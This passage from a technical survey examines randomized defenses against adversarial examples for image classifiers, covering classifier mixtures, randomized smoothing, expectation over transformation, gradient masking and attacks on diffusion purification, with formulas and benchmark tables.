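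The theorem doesn't show that the defender needs a mixture, since a fixed classifier could reach the same value. In the example, a classifier that always answers "negative" does better than the mixture. It is right about the input at 0 wherever the attacker moves it, so its risk is only 1/2. The mixture's risk of 3/4 is optimal only for a defender limited to $f_1$ and $f_2$. Meunier and colleagues left open when randomization is necessary in general. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, mixtures gained just over one point of robust accuracy over a single adversarially trained network, and training two networks took about four times as long as training one.

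### Turning a mixture into a fixed rule

For two classes and no penalty, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues showed in 2023 how to turn any mixture into a fixed classifier that is at least as robust. The classes are labeled 0 and 1, and $h(x)$ is the probability that the mixture outputs 1. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, the threshold rule $h^t$ outputs 1 when $h(x)>t$ and 0 otherwise.

Consider an input of class 0, and let $m$ be the highest value of $h$ that the attacker can reach within the budget. The mixture is then wrong with probability $m$. A threshold rule is wrong if its threshold is below $m$, which is true of a fraction $m$ of all thresholds. The same reasoning works for class 1, where the attacker tries to make $h$ as low as possible. Averaging over all inputs gives, for any finite set of networks,

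$$\eta(h)=\int_0^1\eta(h^t)\,dt .$$

The mixture's risk is the average of the threshold rules' risks, so at least one rule has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

With three equally likely networks, $h$ can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This leaves three different rules, which output 1 when at least one, at least two, or all three of the networks output 1. The table applies these rules to a made-up dataset. In its first four rows, the attacker can fool any one network, but the number of networks that a single perturbation can fool at once varies.

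| Class | Share of inputs | Most networks fooled at once | Random draw | At least one | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk | | | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

Each network alone has a risk of 0.64, more than twice the 0.31 risk of drawing one at random. The three rules also have an average risk of $(0.25+0.19+0.49)/3=0.31$, but the best of them, the majority vote, has a risk of 0.19.

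The majority vote isn't always the best rule. If the second row made up 20% of the inputs and fewer inputs were safe, "at least one" would have a risk of 0.25 and the majority vote 0.30. On Sengupta's counts for the three digit classifiers, the majority vote did even worse than a random draw. The defender therefore has to attack each rule to find out which is best.

If the selection probabilities are unequal, the rules become weighted votes, and there are at most $2^M$ of them for $M$ networks. All these rules generally need answers from several networks for each query, so the defender loses most of the computational savings of a random draw.

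### Why the theorems do not conflict

In the earlier example with four points in the plane, choosing between two straight lines with equal probability had a risk of 1/4, while no single line had a risk below 1/3. With two classifiers there are two threshold rules. One labels a point positive if either classifier does. Under attack, it misclassifies all three negative points, so its risk is 1/2.

The rule that answers "positive" only if both classifiers do has a risk of 0, because the attacker can't fool both at once on any negative point and can't fool either on the positive one. The mixture's risk is 1/4, the average of 1/2 and 0. That is lower than the risk of any straight-line classifier but higher than that of the rule, whose positive region is a wedge that no single straight line can produce.

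Gnecco Heredia and colleagues generalized this to a condition for two-class problems. Suppose that for any two classifiers in a family, the union and the overlap of their positive regions are also positive regions of classifiers in the family. Then mixing classifiers from that family can't lower the best achievable risk. The family of all measurable classifiers, which includes practically any rule one could write down, satisfies this condition. They cite proofs by Pydi and Jog and by Awasthi and colleagues that a fixed classifier in this family attains the lowest possible adversarial risk.

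Neural networks of a given size don't generally satisfy the condition, because combining two of them may require a larger network. A mixture can therefore beat every network of that size, but a larger fixed classifier that combines the mixture's members does at least as well as the mixture. The theorems don't guarantee that training a single larger network would find such a classifier.

The result of Pinot and colleagues depends on the penalty for perturbing an input, not on the size of the family, since they allowed the sign of any continuous function. In their game, an attacker wouldn't accept a penalty of 0.2 for a perturbation that fools a mixture 10% of the time. But the same perturbation always fools some of the threshold rules, and the attacker would accept the penalty against those. The mixture's penalized risk can therefore be lower than the average penalized risk of its threshold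 rules.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, randomizing can beat every fixed classifier even without a penalty. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues analysed this case for finite datasets in 2025. Two inputs of different classes conflict if the attacker can move both to the same point, which is possible when they are no more than twice the budget apart. No fixed classifier can classify both correctly at that point.

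Let $w_i$ be the share of the data at point $i$, and let $q_i$ be the probability of a correct answer there under the worst attack. If a group $e$ of points from different classes can all meet at one spot, their values of $q_i$ can add up to at most 1, because the probabilities of the classifier's answers at that spot add up to 1. The highest possible accuracy under attack is

$$\max_q\sum_i w_iq_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in e}q_i\le 1\ \text{ for every such group } e .$$

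A fixed classifier can only set each $q_i$ to 0 or 1, while a randomized classifier can also use any value in between. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that both kinds of classifier can reach their maximum.

One of their examples has five equally common points, each of a different class, arranged in a ring so that each conflicts only with its two neighbours. A fixed classifier can protect at most two of them, because any three would include a pair of neighbours, so its risk is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can choose between two neighbours' classes with equal probability at any input an attacker can reach from both. It is then correct half the time on every point, so its risk is 1/2.

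The advantage can be much larger. Suppose there are $K$ equally common points, each of a different class, and the attacker can move any two of them to the same input, but never three. A fixed classifier can protect only one point, so its risk is $1-1/K$, while a randomized classifier again achieves 1/2. With ten classes, the risks are 0.9 and 0.5.

By the theorem, such an advantage is possible for a given set of points only if the set contains at least one of two arrangements. The first is a group of points in which every pair conflicts but the whole group can't meet at one spot. The second is found in the graph that joins each conflicting pair with a line. It is either a ring of an odd number of points, at least five, with no other lines between them, or the reverse of such a ring, in which lines join exactly the pairs that the ring leaves unjoined. If either arrangement is present, randomizing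 helps for some choices of how common the points are, but not for all.

Neither arrangement can occur with two classes. No three points can all conflict with one another, and every ring has an even number of points because it alternates between the classes. This gives a second proof that randomizing has no advantage over the best fixed classifier when there are two classes. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the regions the attacker can reach are boxes, and boxes that all overlap in pairs share a point. This rules out the first arrangement but not the rings, and with enough classes and dimensions the advantage can still be arbitrarily close to 1/2.

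These theorems concern the best classifier that could exist for a known, finite dataset, so they don't predict the gain from mixing trained networks. If any two points of different classes are more than twice the budget apart, there are no conflicts, and some fixed classifier has zero risk. Even for a finite dataset, checking whether the advantage reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so probably no method can do it efficiently in every case.

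### One draw or a vote over many

A randomized classifier can answer with a single draw or return the most common answer from many draws. If each draw is right 60% of the time on a perturbed input, a single draw is wrong 40% of the time, but a majority vote over 101 independent draws is wrong only about 2% of the time. If each draw is right only 40% of the time and the wrong draws agree on a class, the vote is wrong about 98% of the time. Voting makes the classifier's answers nearly fixed, and the attacker now aims to push the probability of a correct draw below one half.

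Randomized smoothing is a vote of this kind. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs one network on all of them, and returns the most common class. The noise added to each pixel value usually follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the attacker changes the picture a little, the distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the original one, so the vote can't change much.

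This makes it possible to calculate a certified radius, which is a distance within which no change to the picture can alter the vote. Suppose the network gives the winning class for a share $p$ of the noisy copies. The worst case is a network with a flat boundary. If the picture is at a distance $d$ from that boundary, the noise leaves it on the same side with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker has to move the picture all the way to the boundary before the winning class loses its majority. The radius is therefore

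$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this radius holds for any network. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, it is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$ in $\ell_2$ distance, which exceeds the 0.5 perturbation limit usually used for CIFAR-10.

The defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.56.

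A single noisy draw has a weaker guarantee than the vote. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, proved that an $\ell_2$ perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can raise the error of such a classifier by at most $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma)-1$. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, that is 38 percentage points. In the example with $p=0.9$, such a perturbation cannot change the vote, but this bound allows a single draw's chance of giving the same class to fall to 52%. The paper's CIFAR-10 networks classified over 82% of unaltered pictures correctly and had a guaranteed accuracy of 45% at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

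The threshold theorem also applies to noise. For two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues showed that a smoothed classifier with a suitable threshold is at least as robust as one that answers from a single noisy copy of the input. The best threshold may differ from the one-half threshold of an ordinary vote.

### Fixing the random choices in advance

A defender can also fix the random choices before deployment, by drawing $k$ settings of the randomness once, such as $k$ noise patterns or $k$ networks, and always returning the majority answer over them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) proved that this can preserve robustness even if the attacker knows all $k$ settings.

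The vote can fail on inputs where a single draw is wrong nearly half the time or more under the worst attack. The theorem bounds the vote's risk by the share of such inputs plus a small term, and this share can be about twice the original classifier's risk. For example, if a single draw is wrong half the time on 20% of inputs and never on the rest, its risk is 10%, but the vote may fail on the whole 20%. If a single draw is instead wrong 10% of the time on every input, the risk is still 10%, but a vote over enough settings has almost no risk.

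The number of settings that guarantees this result grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbed versions the attacker can choose from, which must be finite. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to $17^{3072}$ versions. If "close to half" means at least 40%, and the allowance is 1%, the theorem's formula gives about 87 million settings. Fewer may be enough, but the proof doesn't show that a small ensemble is safe.

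Ahmadi and colleagues adapted a CIFAR-10 defense by Dong and Xu in which random numbers replace three-quarters of the filters in the network's first layer. They trained eleven networks, each with its own permanent random filters, and took a majority vote. They compared this vote with one over 30 fresh draws of the filters in the original defense.

| Accuracy (%) | Vote of eleven fixed networks | Vote over 30 fresh draws |
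|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| One-step attack | 66.0 | 64.5 |
| PGD | 63.0 | 62.5 |
| AutoAttack | 67.0 | 65.9 |

The vote of fixed networks did slightly better throughout, so fresh randomness gave no visible advantage. But both defenses scored higher under AutoAttack, normally the stronger attack, than under PGD. This suggests that the attacks did not work properly against the votes and that the true robust accuracies are lower.

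### What a certificate covers

A certificate from randomized smoothing covers every perturbation within the radius, including those from attacks not yet invented. It remains valid even if the attacker knows the network and the noise distribution. If the system certifies a radius of 0.64 for a picture that someone has already altered, the original would have received the same answer, provided it lies within that distance.

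The certificate guarantees only that the vote's answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong. It doesn't cover the underlying network or a single noisy draw. When $p$ is estimated by sampling, the certificate itself also has a small chance of being wrong.

The certificate also covers only the chosen measure of distance. A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture has an $\ell_2$ size of 1.74. To certify that radius with $\sigma=0.5$, the network would have to give the same class for more than 99.97% of the noisy copies. Rotating a picture or placing a sticker on an object in it can change the picture by far more than any of these radii.

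A random draw from a few ordinary networks has no such certificate, as Pinot and colleagues acknowledged about the mixtures they trained in 2020. Their evidence for robustness was the mixtures' accuracy under the attacks they had tried.

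## Expectation over transformation

An attack can fail against a randomized defense even when a successful perturbation exists. PGD calculates each step from a gradient, and a randomized defense gives a different gradient each time. If one gradient brightens a pixel and the next darkens it, the two steps cancel. After many steps, the perturbation may be little better than noise. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named these "stochastic gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They are one form of gradient masking, in which a defense deprives the attacker of useful gradients. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes masking as breaking the attacker's optimizer without moving the decision boundaries much.

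A random draw can lower the true adversarial risk by the matching penny gap, whereas masking lowers only the measured risk, because the harmful perturbation is still within the budget and a better search can find it. Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a search that accounts for the random choices.

### Averaging over the random choices

Let $t$ stand for the outcome of all the defense's random choices and $f_t$ for the classifier that results. The attacker knows the probabilities $p(t)$ but not which outcome will come up, so EOT looks for a perturbation that raises the average loss:

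$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f_t(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

To climb this average, the attacker needs its gradient. If there are finitely many outcomes, the average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\sum_t p(t)\,L(f_t(x),y)=\sum_t p(t)\,\nabla_x L(f_t(x),y).$$

The same exchange works for continuous random choices under mild conditions, provided that the probabilities don't depend on the input. The right-hand side is itself an average, so the attacker can estimate it from $m$ sampled outcomes:

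$$\hat g=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(f_{t_j}(x),y).$$

At each step, the attacker draws $m$ new outcomes, computes the gradient for each at the current perturbed image, and takes a PGD step along their average. For a randomized ensemble of $M$ networks, the expected gradient is a sum of only $M$ terms, so the attacker can compute it exactly. However, raising the average loss doesn't always raise the chance of a wrong answer.

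A single pixel value shows how averaging helps. Suppose the average gradient there is 0.2, but individual draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. The average of $m$ draws has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt m$. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the results for an attack of 100 steps are:

| Draws per step | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the correct sign | Gradient computations |
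|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 58% | 100 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 84% | 2,500 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 98% | 10,000 |

Each gradient computation runs the whole defense forwards and backwards once. Halving the noise takes four times as many of them.

### From a printed turtle to random defenses

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) to attack classifiers that receive images from a camera. Ordinary adversarial pictures often stopped working when someone photographed them from a different angle or in different light. The paper treated these changes as random transformations and optimized each picture to fool the classifier on average across them.

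They first altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures so that the network would assign each one a randomly chosen wrong class, even after random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, the network assigned the chosen class to 96.4% of the transformed copies. They then optimized the surface patterns of ten three-dimensional computer models, averaging over 40 simulated views at each step and reusing up to 80% of the previous step's views to save computation. These patterns produced the chosen class in 83.4% of new views.

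Finally, they printed two objects in colour. The network labelled a toy turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in only two. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs and classified it correctly in ten.

A defense that randomly rotates or rescales each picture before classifying it poses the same problem for an attacker as a camera's changing viewpoint. The defense is easier to attack, however, because its random choices follow a known program, while real lighting and printing errors have to be approximated.

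Athalye and colleagues also found in their experiments that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. If the perturbation's size is limited, enough variety could therefore leave some images with no perturbation that works for most random draws. Whether a particular defense has that much variety has to be tested.

### Random resizing and activation pruning

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, added two random operations in front of an existing ImageNet network. The first resizes a 299-pixel-square picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels. The second places it at a random position in a 331-pixel-square frame of zeros. Together they allow 12,528 patterns. The network needs no retraining, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures falls by at most 2.7 points.

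Xie and colleagues tested three attackers. One didn't know about the random operations, one attacked a single fixed pattern, and one attacked 21 fixed patterns together. The table shows the defended Inception-v3 network's accuracy, in percent, on pictures it had originally classified correctly. The one-step attack could change each pixel value by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Patterns in the attack | One-step | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
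|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| One | 51.8 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| 21 | 32.8 | 81.3 | 62.9 |

The last row suggested that the defense was weak, since accuracy fell sharply once the attacker averaged over a few patterns. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible", but EOT needs only a random sample of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that the 21-pattern attack had overfit to those patterns. When they drew new patterns at every step, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% with a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. They also made the network give a wrong class of their choosing every time, even though they counted an attack as successful only if all ten random draws gave a wrong answer.

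Xie's team had already placed second of 107 with this defense in Google Brain's 2017 competition, which ran every submitted defense against every submitted attack. Their entry combined the random operations with an adversarially trained network and averaged the predictions over 30 patterns. It scored 0.924 in the official results, behind a team from Tsinghua University with 0.953. The adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th.

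These scores are averages over attacks, and the attackers didn't know which defenses they would face. Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defense's accuracy against whichever attack lowered it most. This was 25.2% for Xie's team and 11.8% for the winners. The highest, 53.6%, came from the team in 24th place.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of the activations, or intermediate values, in each layer of the network to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Its designers had attacked it with only one gradient step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each. They also had to fix a numerical fault in the defense, which divided by numbers close to zero and made the gradients explode. The underlying CIFAR-10 network classified 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, and pruning lowered this slightly. Under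 their attack, accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The averaged gradient is only approximate here because the pruning probabilities depend on the input, but it was accurate enough for the attack to succeed.

Both defenses were among nine that researchers presented at a single 2018 conference, claiming white-box security without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. In one of the six, Guo and colleagues rebuilt images from randomly chosen patches of clean images. They had attributed the defense's strength to attackers not knowing the random choices, but the attack reduced its accuracy from over 60% to 0%.

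### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff and colleagues responded in 2019 with a defence that used far more randomness, the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). It draws from 25 image operations in ten groups, including JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming and colour changes, and applies a random selection in a random order, each with random settings. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents BaRT as a reply to EOT and notes that choosing $k$ operations out of $n$ in order gives $n!/(n-k)!$ sequences. Choosing five out of 25 gives 6,375,600 sequences, not counting the random settings. Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT had 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet.

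According to *Beware the Black-Box*, Raff and colleagues used both EOT and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in their tests. BPDA handles operations that have no usable gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the output. BPDA runs the real operation forwards but replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. For the substitute, Raff and colleagues trained a small network to imitate each operation.

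*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) showed that these imitations were the weak point of the test. Each output pixel of an imitation could depend only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it, so no imitation could reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much farther across a 224-pixel-wide picture. The imitations had also been trained on untransformed pictures, whereas BaRT feeds the output of each operation into the next. Because the operations are chained, one poor imitation could spoil the whole gradient.

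The researchers rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and ran the same 40-step attack at a budget of 16/255 with gradients computed in different ways. Accuracy was 88.1% without an attack. It fell to 52.3% with the imitations, to 36.5% when the attack ignored the operations while computing gradients, and to 25.2% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed.

Sitawarin and colleagues designed a stronger defense of the same kind to test whether better settings could make it robust. They used only operations with exact gradients, tuned the settings automatically for robustness, and averaged the network's predictions over several randomly transformed copies of each picture. The table shows percent accuracy, at 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

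| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 81.1 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5 | 61.1 |
| Ordinary EOT | 70.8 | 33.8 |
| Their improved attack | 6.3 | 29.9 |

Their attack is still EOT, with three changes to deal with noisy gradients. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each random draw and averages the losses. The improved attack first averages the network's raw scores, then maximizes the difference between the highest wrong score and the correct one, which makes the gradient vary less from draw to draw. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, because these transfer better between draws. The third change is to combine several kinds of momentum. Momentum alone reduced Imagenette accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. The full attack kept improving for more than a thousand steps.

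Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned defense held up better on CIFAR-10, keeping 29.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites a similar 29% for BaRT on CIFAR-10 under a customized white-box attack, and counts it among the few defenses to keep some robustness. But ordinary adversarial training, with no randomness, reached 45% to 47% in Sitawarin and colleagues' comparison. Adding it to their random defense gave 41.3% on CIFAR-10 and only 8.7% on Imagenette. They blamed the weak attack used in training, which they had to limit to 50 steps.

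### How much randomness is enough

EOT was unnecessary against many of these defenses. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated five published attacks on random defenses, using one random draw per step instead of 10 to 1,000 and otherwise changing only the number and size of the steps.

| Defense | Gradients with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
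|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues (input transformations) | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues (resizing and padding) | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues (activation pruning) | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

With EOT, the success rate had been 100% in each case. So 200 gradient computations were enough to defeat a defense with 12,528 patterns.

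This is because an iterative attack already averages over its own steps. In the single-pixel example, one draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time. After 200 small steps, the pixel has moved a net average of about 32 steps in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 14, so the useful direction is clear despite the noise. Large steps prevent this averaging because the pixel keeps hitting the edge of the budget, so its position depends mostly on the last few draws.

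EOT helped when there was more randomness. Against randomized smoothing with a noise level of 0.5, a targeted attack using 1,000 gradient computations succeeded 34.8% of the time with one draw per step, and 40.3% of the time with ten draws per step and a tenth as many steps.

A defender could respond by adding more randomness, but then the network makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The usual remedy is to train it on randomly transformed pictures until the transformations no longer affect its answers. Gao and colleagues argued that this also removes the protection, because transforming a picture can't stop an attack if the network gives the same answer either way.

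They illustrate this with two equally common classes of numbers, which follow bell curves of standard deviation 1 centred at −1 and +1. The undefended classifier goes by the sign of the number. The defense adds a random amount that averages 1. Retraining then moves the boundary from 0 to 1 to compensate, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining randomness. If the random amount has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift a number by 0.5, their formulas give these percentages:

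| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Random amount added | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| After retraining | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Majority vote | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Gao and colleagues define robustness by the last column, which rises when the defense adds randomness and falls back as the classifier recovers. In the middle column, the defense never gets more inputs right under attack than the undefended classifier does. It appears more robust only because it already misclassifies many of the inputs that the attacker would have changed.

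Real networks showed the same trade-off. With up to six BaRT operations on Imagenette, retraining raised accuracy on unaltered images above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

### How a standard test can miss the weakness

AutoAttack is a package of four attacks that researchers can use without tuning them for each defense. The standard version runs the attacks in turn, each on the images where the earlier ones failed. Three use gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that raise the loss. A separate version for randomized defenses runs only the two forms of PGD, with 20 random draws of the defense per step.

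Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a randomized ensemble that almost entirely escaped these attacks. It picks one of three CIFAR-10 networks with equal probability. Each network is an adversarially trained classifier with a small denoising network in front of it. The researchers trained the denoiser for at most one pass through the data, with a tiny learning rate. It barely changes a picture, but it makes the gradients nearly useless.

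They attacked 500 images at a budget of 8/255, using the version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses and then Square Attack. The table shows the accuracy (%) remaining after each stage for networks whose classifiers were adversarially trained at 2/255.

| Attack | One network | Random draw of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 94.4 |
| Gradient attacks | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Square Attack added | 41.0 | 90.8 |
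| Adaptive attack | 15.2 | 18.2 |

The denoiser stopped the gradient attacks, and the random draw stopped Square Attack. Square Attack compares the loss before and after each change, but if the two losses come from different networks, their difference is a poor measure of the change's effect. With both protections in place, accuracy under AutoAttack was 90.8%, well above that of the best deterministic models on RobustBench.

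Because the denoiser leaves images nearly unchanged, the researchers left it out when building their adaptive attack. They computed perturbations against the classifiers alone, then ran the perturbed images through the complete system, and accuracy fell to 18.2%.

AutoAttack does work against some randomized ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues also tested three networks with different architectures and no denoisers, all adversarially trained at 8/255. The networks were 52% accurate on average when attacked separately. A random draw among them scored 64% under PGD without EOT but 47% under AutoAttack, so averaging over the random draws removed the apparent 12-point benefit.

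Sitawarin and colleagues had found another fault in AutoAttack, which usually stops attacking a picture after the first wrong answer. That makes sense for a deterministic network, but a random defense may classify the same perturbed picture correctly on the next draw. AutoAttack's version for random defenses did even worse than the standard one against their Imagenette defense, leaving it with 88.6% accuracy.

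Some signs of masking are visible without a new attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to be suspicious if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Accuracy should also fall to zero when the attacker can change the image without limit. Boytsov and colleagues' networks failed this check, since they still classified some images correctly when the attacker could set every pixel to any value.

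*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by requiring every classifier on its leaderboard to give the same answer each time it runs on the same input, which excludes random defenses. Croce and colleagues note that EOT isn't always enough, that noisy gradients make standard attacks much weaker, and that robust accuracy needs a different definition when answers vary. For similar reasons, they exclude networks with zero gradients and those that run an optimization for every query. They accept that randomness can improve robustness and support certificates, and they promised to lift the restriction on random defenses if a reliable standard test became available. When AutoAttack detects a random defense, it only prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues describe as easy to miss.

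### Diffusion purification and other recent defenses

Much of the recent work on random defenses concerns purification, which tries to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. DiffPure, from 2022, adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images over many small steps. The perturbation is meant to disappear along with the noise. DiffPure's designers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of 45.83%.

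Attackers have to deal with limited memory as well as randomness. An exact gradient has to pass back through every purification step, and storing the intermediate calculations takes more memory than most researchers have. The DiffPure paper therefore used approximate gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) stores only the intermediate images and the noise, then recalculates each step on the way back. This takes longer, but the memory needed for the calculations doesn't grow with the number of purification steps. The paper combines these exact gradients with EOT, using 20 random draws per attack step.

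They scored each defense by its average prediction over 50 purifications of each picture. The table compares their results, in percent, with those of DiffAttack, an earlier attack on purification.

| Defense | No attack | DiffAttack, as published | DiffAttack, rescored | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion (as in DiffPure) | 93.3 | 46.9 | 61.6 | 42.8 |
| Discrete diffusion | 92.9 | 54.7 | 67.7 | 35.3 |
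| Energy-based model | 85.7 | – | – | 6.1 |

The energy-based model purifies an image by moving it in small, noisy steps towards images that a trained network rates as likely. It kept almost no robustness. The rescored column shows that random answers can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Du and colleagues warn against counting an attack as successful at the first wrong answer, because that answer may come from a chance failure of the purification.

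The diffusion defenses kept 35% to 43%, but their randomness may have contributed little to this. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) built deterministic versions of DiffPure, an energy-based defense and randomized smoothing. These were about as robust under PGD as the random originals, so the robustness apparently came from the purification or smoothing itself.

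Computing power still limits these tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports spending about 2,000 hours of graphics-processor time on one attack against a diffusion defense. A second attack, on a weaker nine-step version, took two days on two processors for 64 pictures and reduced estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) left one competing defense out of its adaptive tests because each evaluation required three diffusion passes. For the others, it ignored the purification when computing gradients. Similar shortcuts have overstated robustness before.

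The number of draws also affects the result. *DRIFT* (2025) tested its own random defense with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. At 8/255, accuracy fell by about 19 points as the draws increased from 5 to 20, including 6.3 points between 10 and 20. The attack was still improving, so 20 draws may not have been enough. *NADD* (2026), a diffusion defense, also uses 20.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for another random defense, slightly above the best model on RobustBench. That figure comes from 100 steps of PGD with only five draws per step. The paper also ran AutoAttack's version for random defenses, Square Attack and a transfer attack. The figure is doubtful even if no published attack has broken the defense, because Boytsov and colleagues' ensemble passed the same AutoAttack and Square Attack tests, but an attack designed for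 it succeeded on most pictures.

Randomness hinders an attacker more when the attacker can only send queries and read the scores, because averaging then takes extra queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying a network's raw scores by a random factor to confuse such attackers. In its tests, Square Attack with averaging succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier defense that adds random noise, and 70% against two others. Averaging ten answers at each of 1,000 steps took 10,000 queries per picture. Random scaling was more robust, lowering the attacker's success rate by roughly 45% or more.

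*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tested random scaling again, with EOT and a second adaptive attack, and found it less robust than the paper's own deterministic defense. The paper argues that random defenses mainly add variance to the scores, and an attacker can remove this variance by averaging, while a deterministic defense can mislead the attacker in the same direction every time.

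## Attacks built for random selection among networks

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proposed a mixture of networks in *Randomization matters* and tested it with expectation over transformation, which raised the networks' average loss. Against this attack, the mixture scored far higher than adversarial training. Two years later, an attack designed for random selection eliminated that advantage.

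### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues called their method boosted adversarial training. It produces two networks and a pair of selection probabilities:

1. Train the first network adversarially, using 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.
2. Attack this network on every training picture and save the perturbed pictures.
3. Train the second network on the saved pictures in the ordinary way, without attacking it.
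4. Try different selection probabilities and keep the best pair.

The design follows a theorem that mixing a classifier with the best response to the optimal attack against it lowers the penalized risk. The second network approximates that best response by learning to classify correctly the perturbed inputs that fool the first, so the attacker should have to guess which network will be used.

The published results come from a mixture that uses the first network 80% of the time. The table shows accuracy in percent. The Carlini–Wagner attack has an $\ell_2$ limit.

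| Test | One adversarially trained network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 83 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 0.031 | 42 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner at 0.4 | 60 | 60 |
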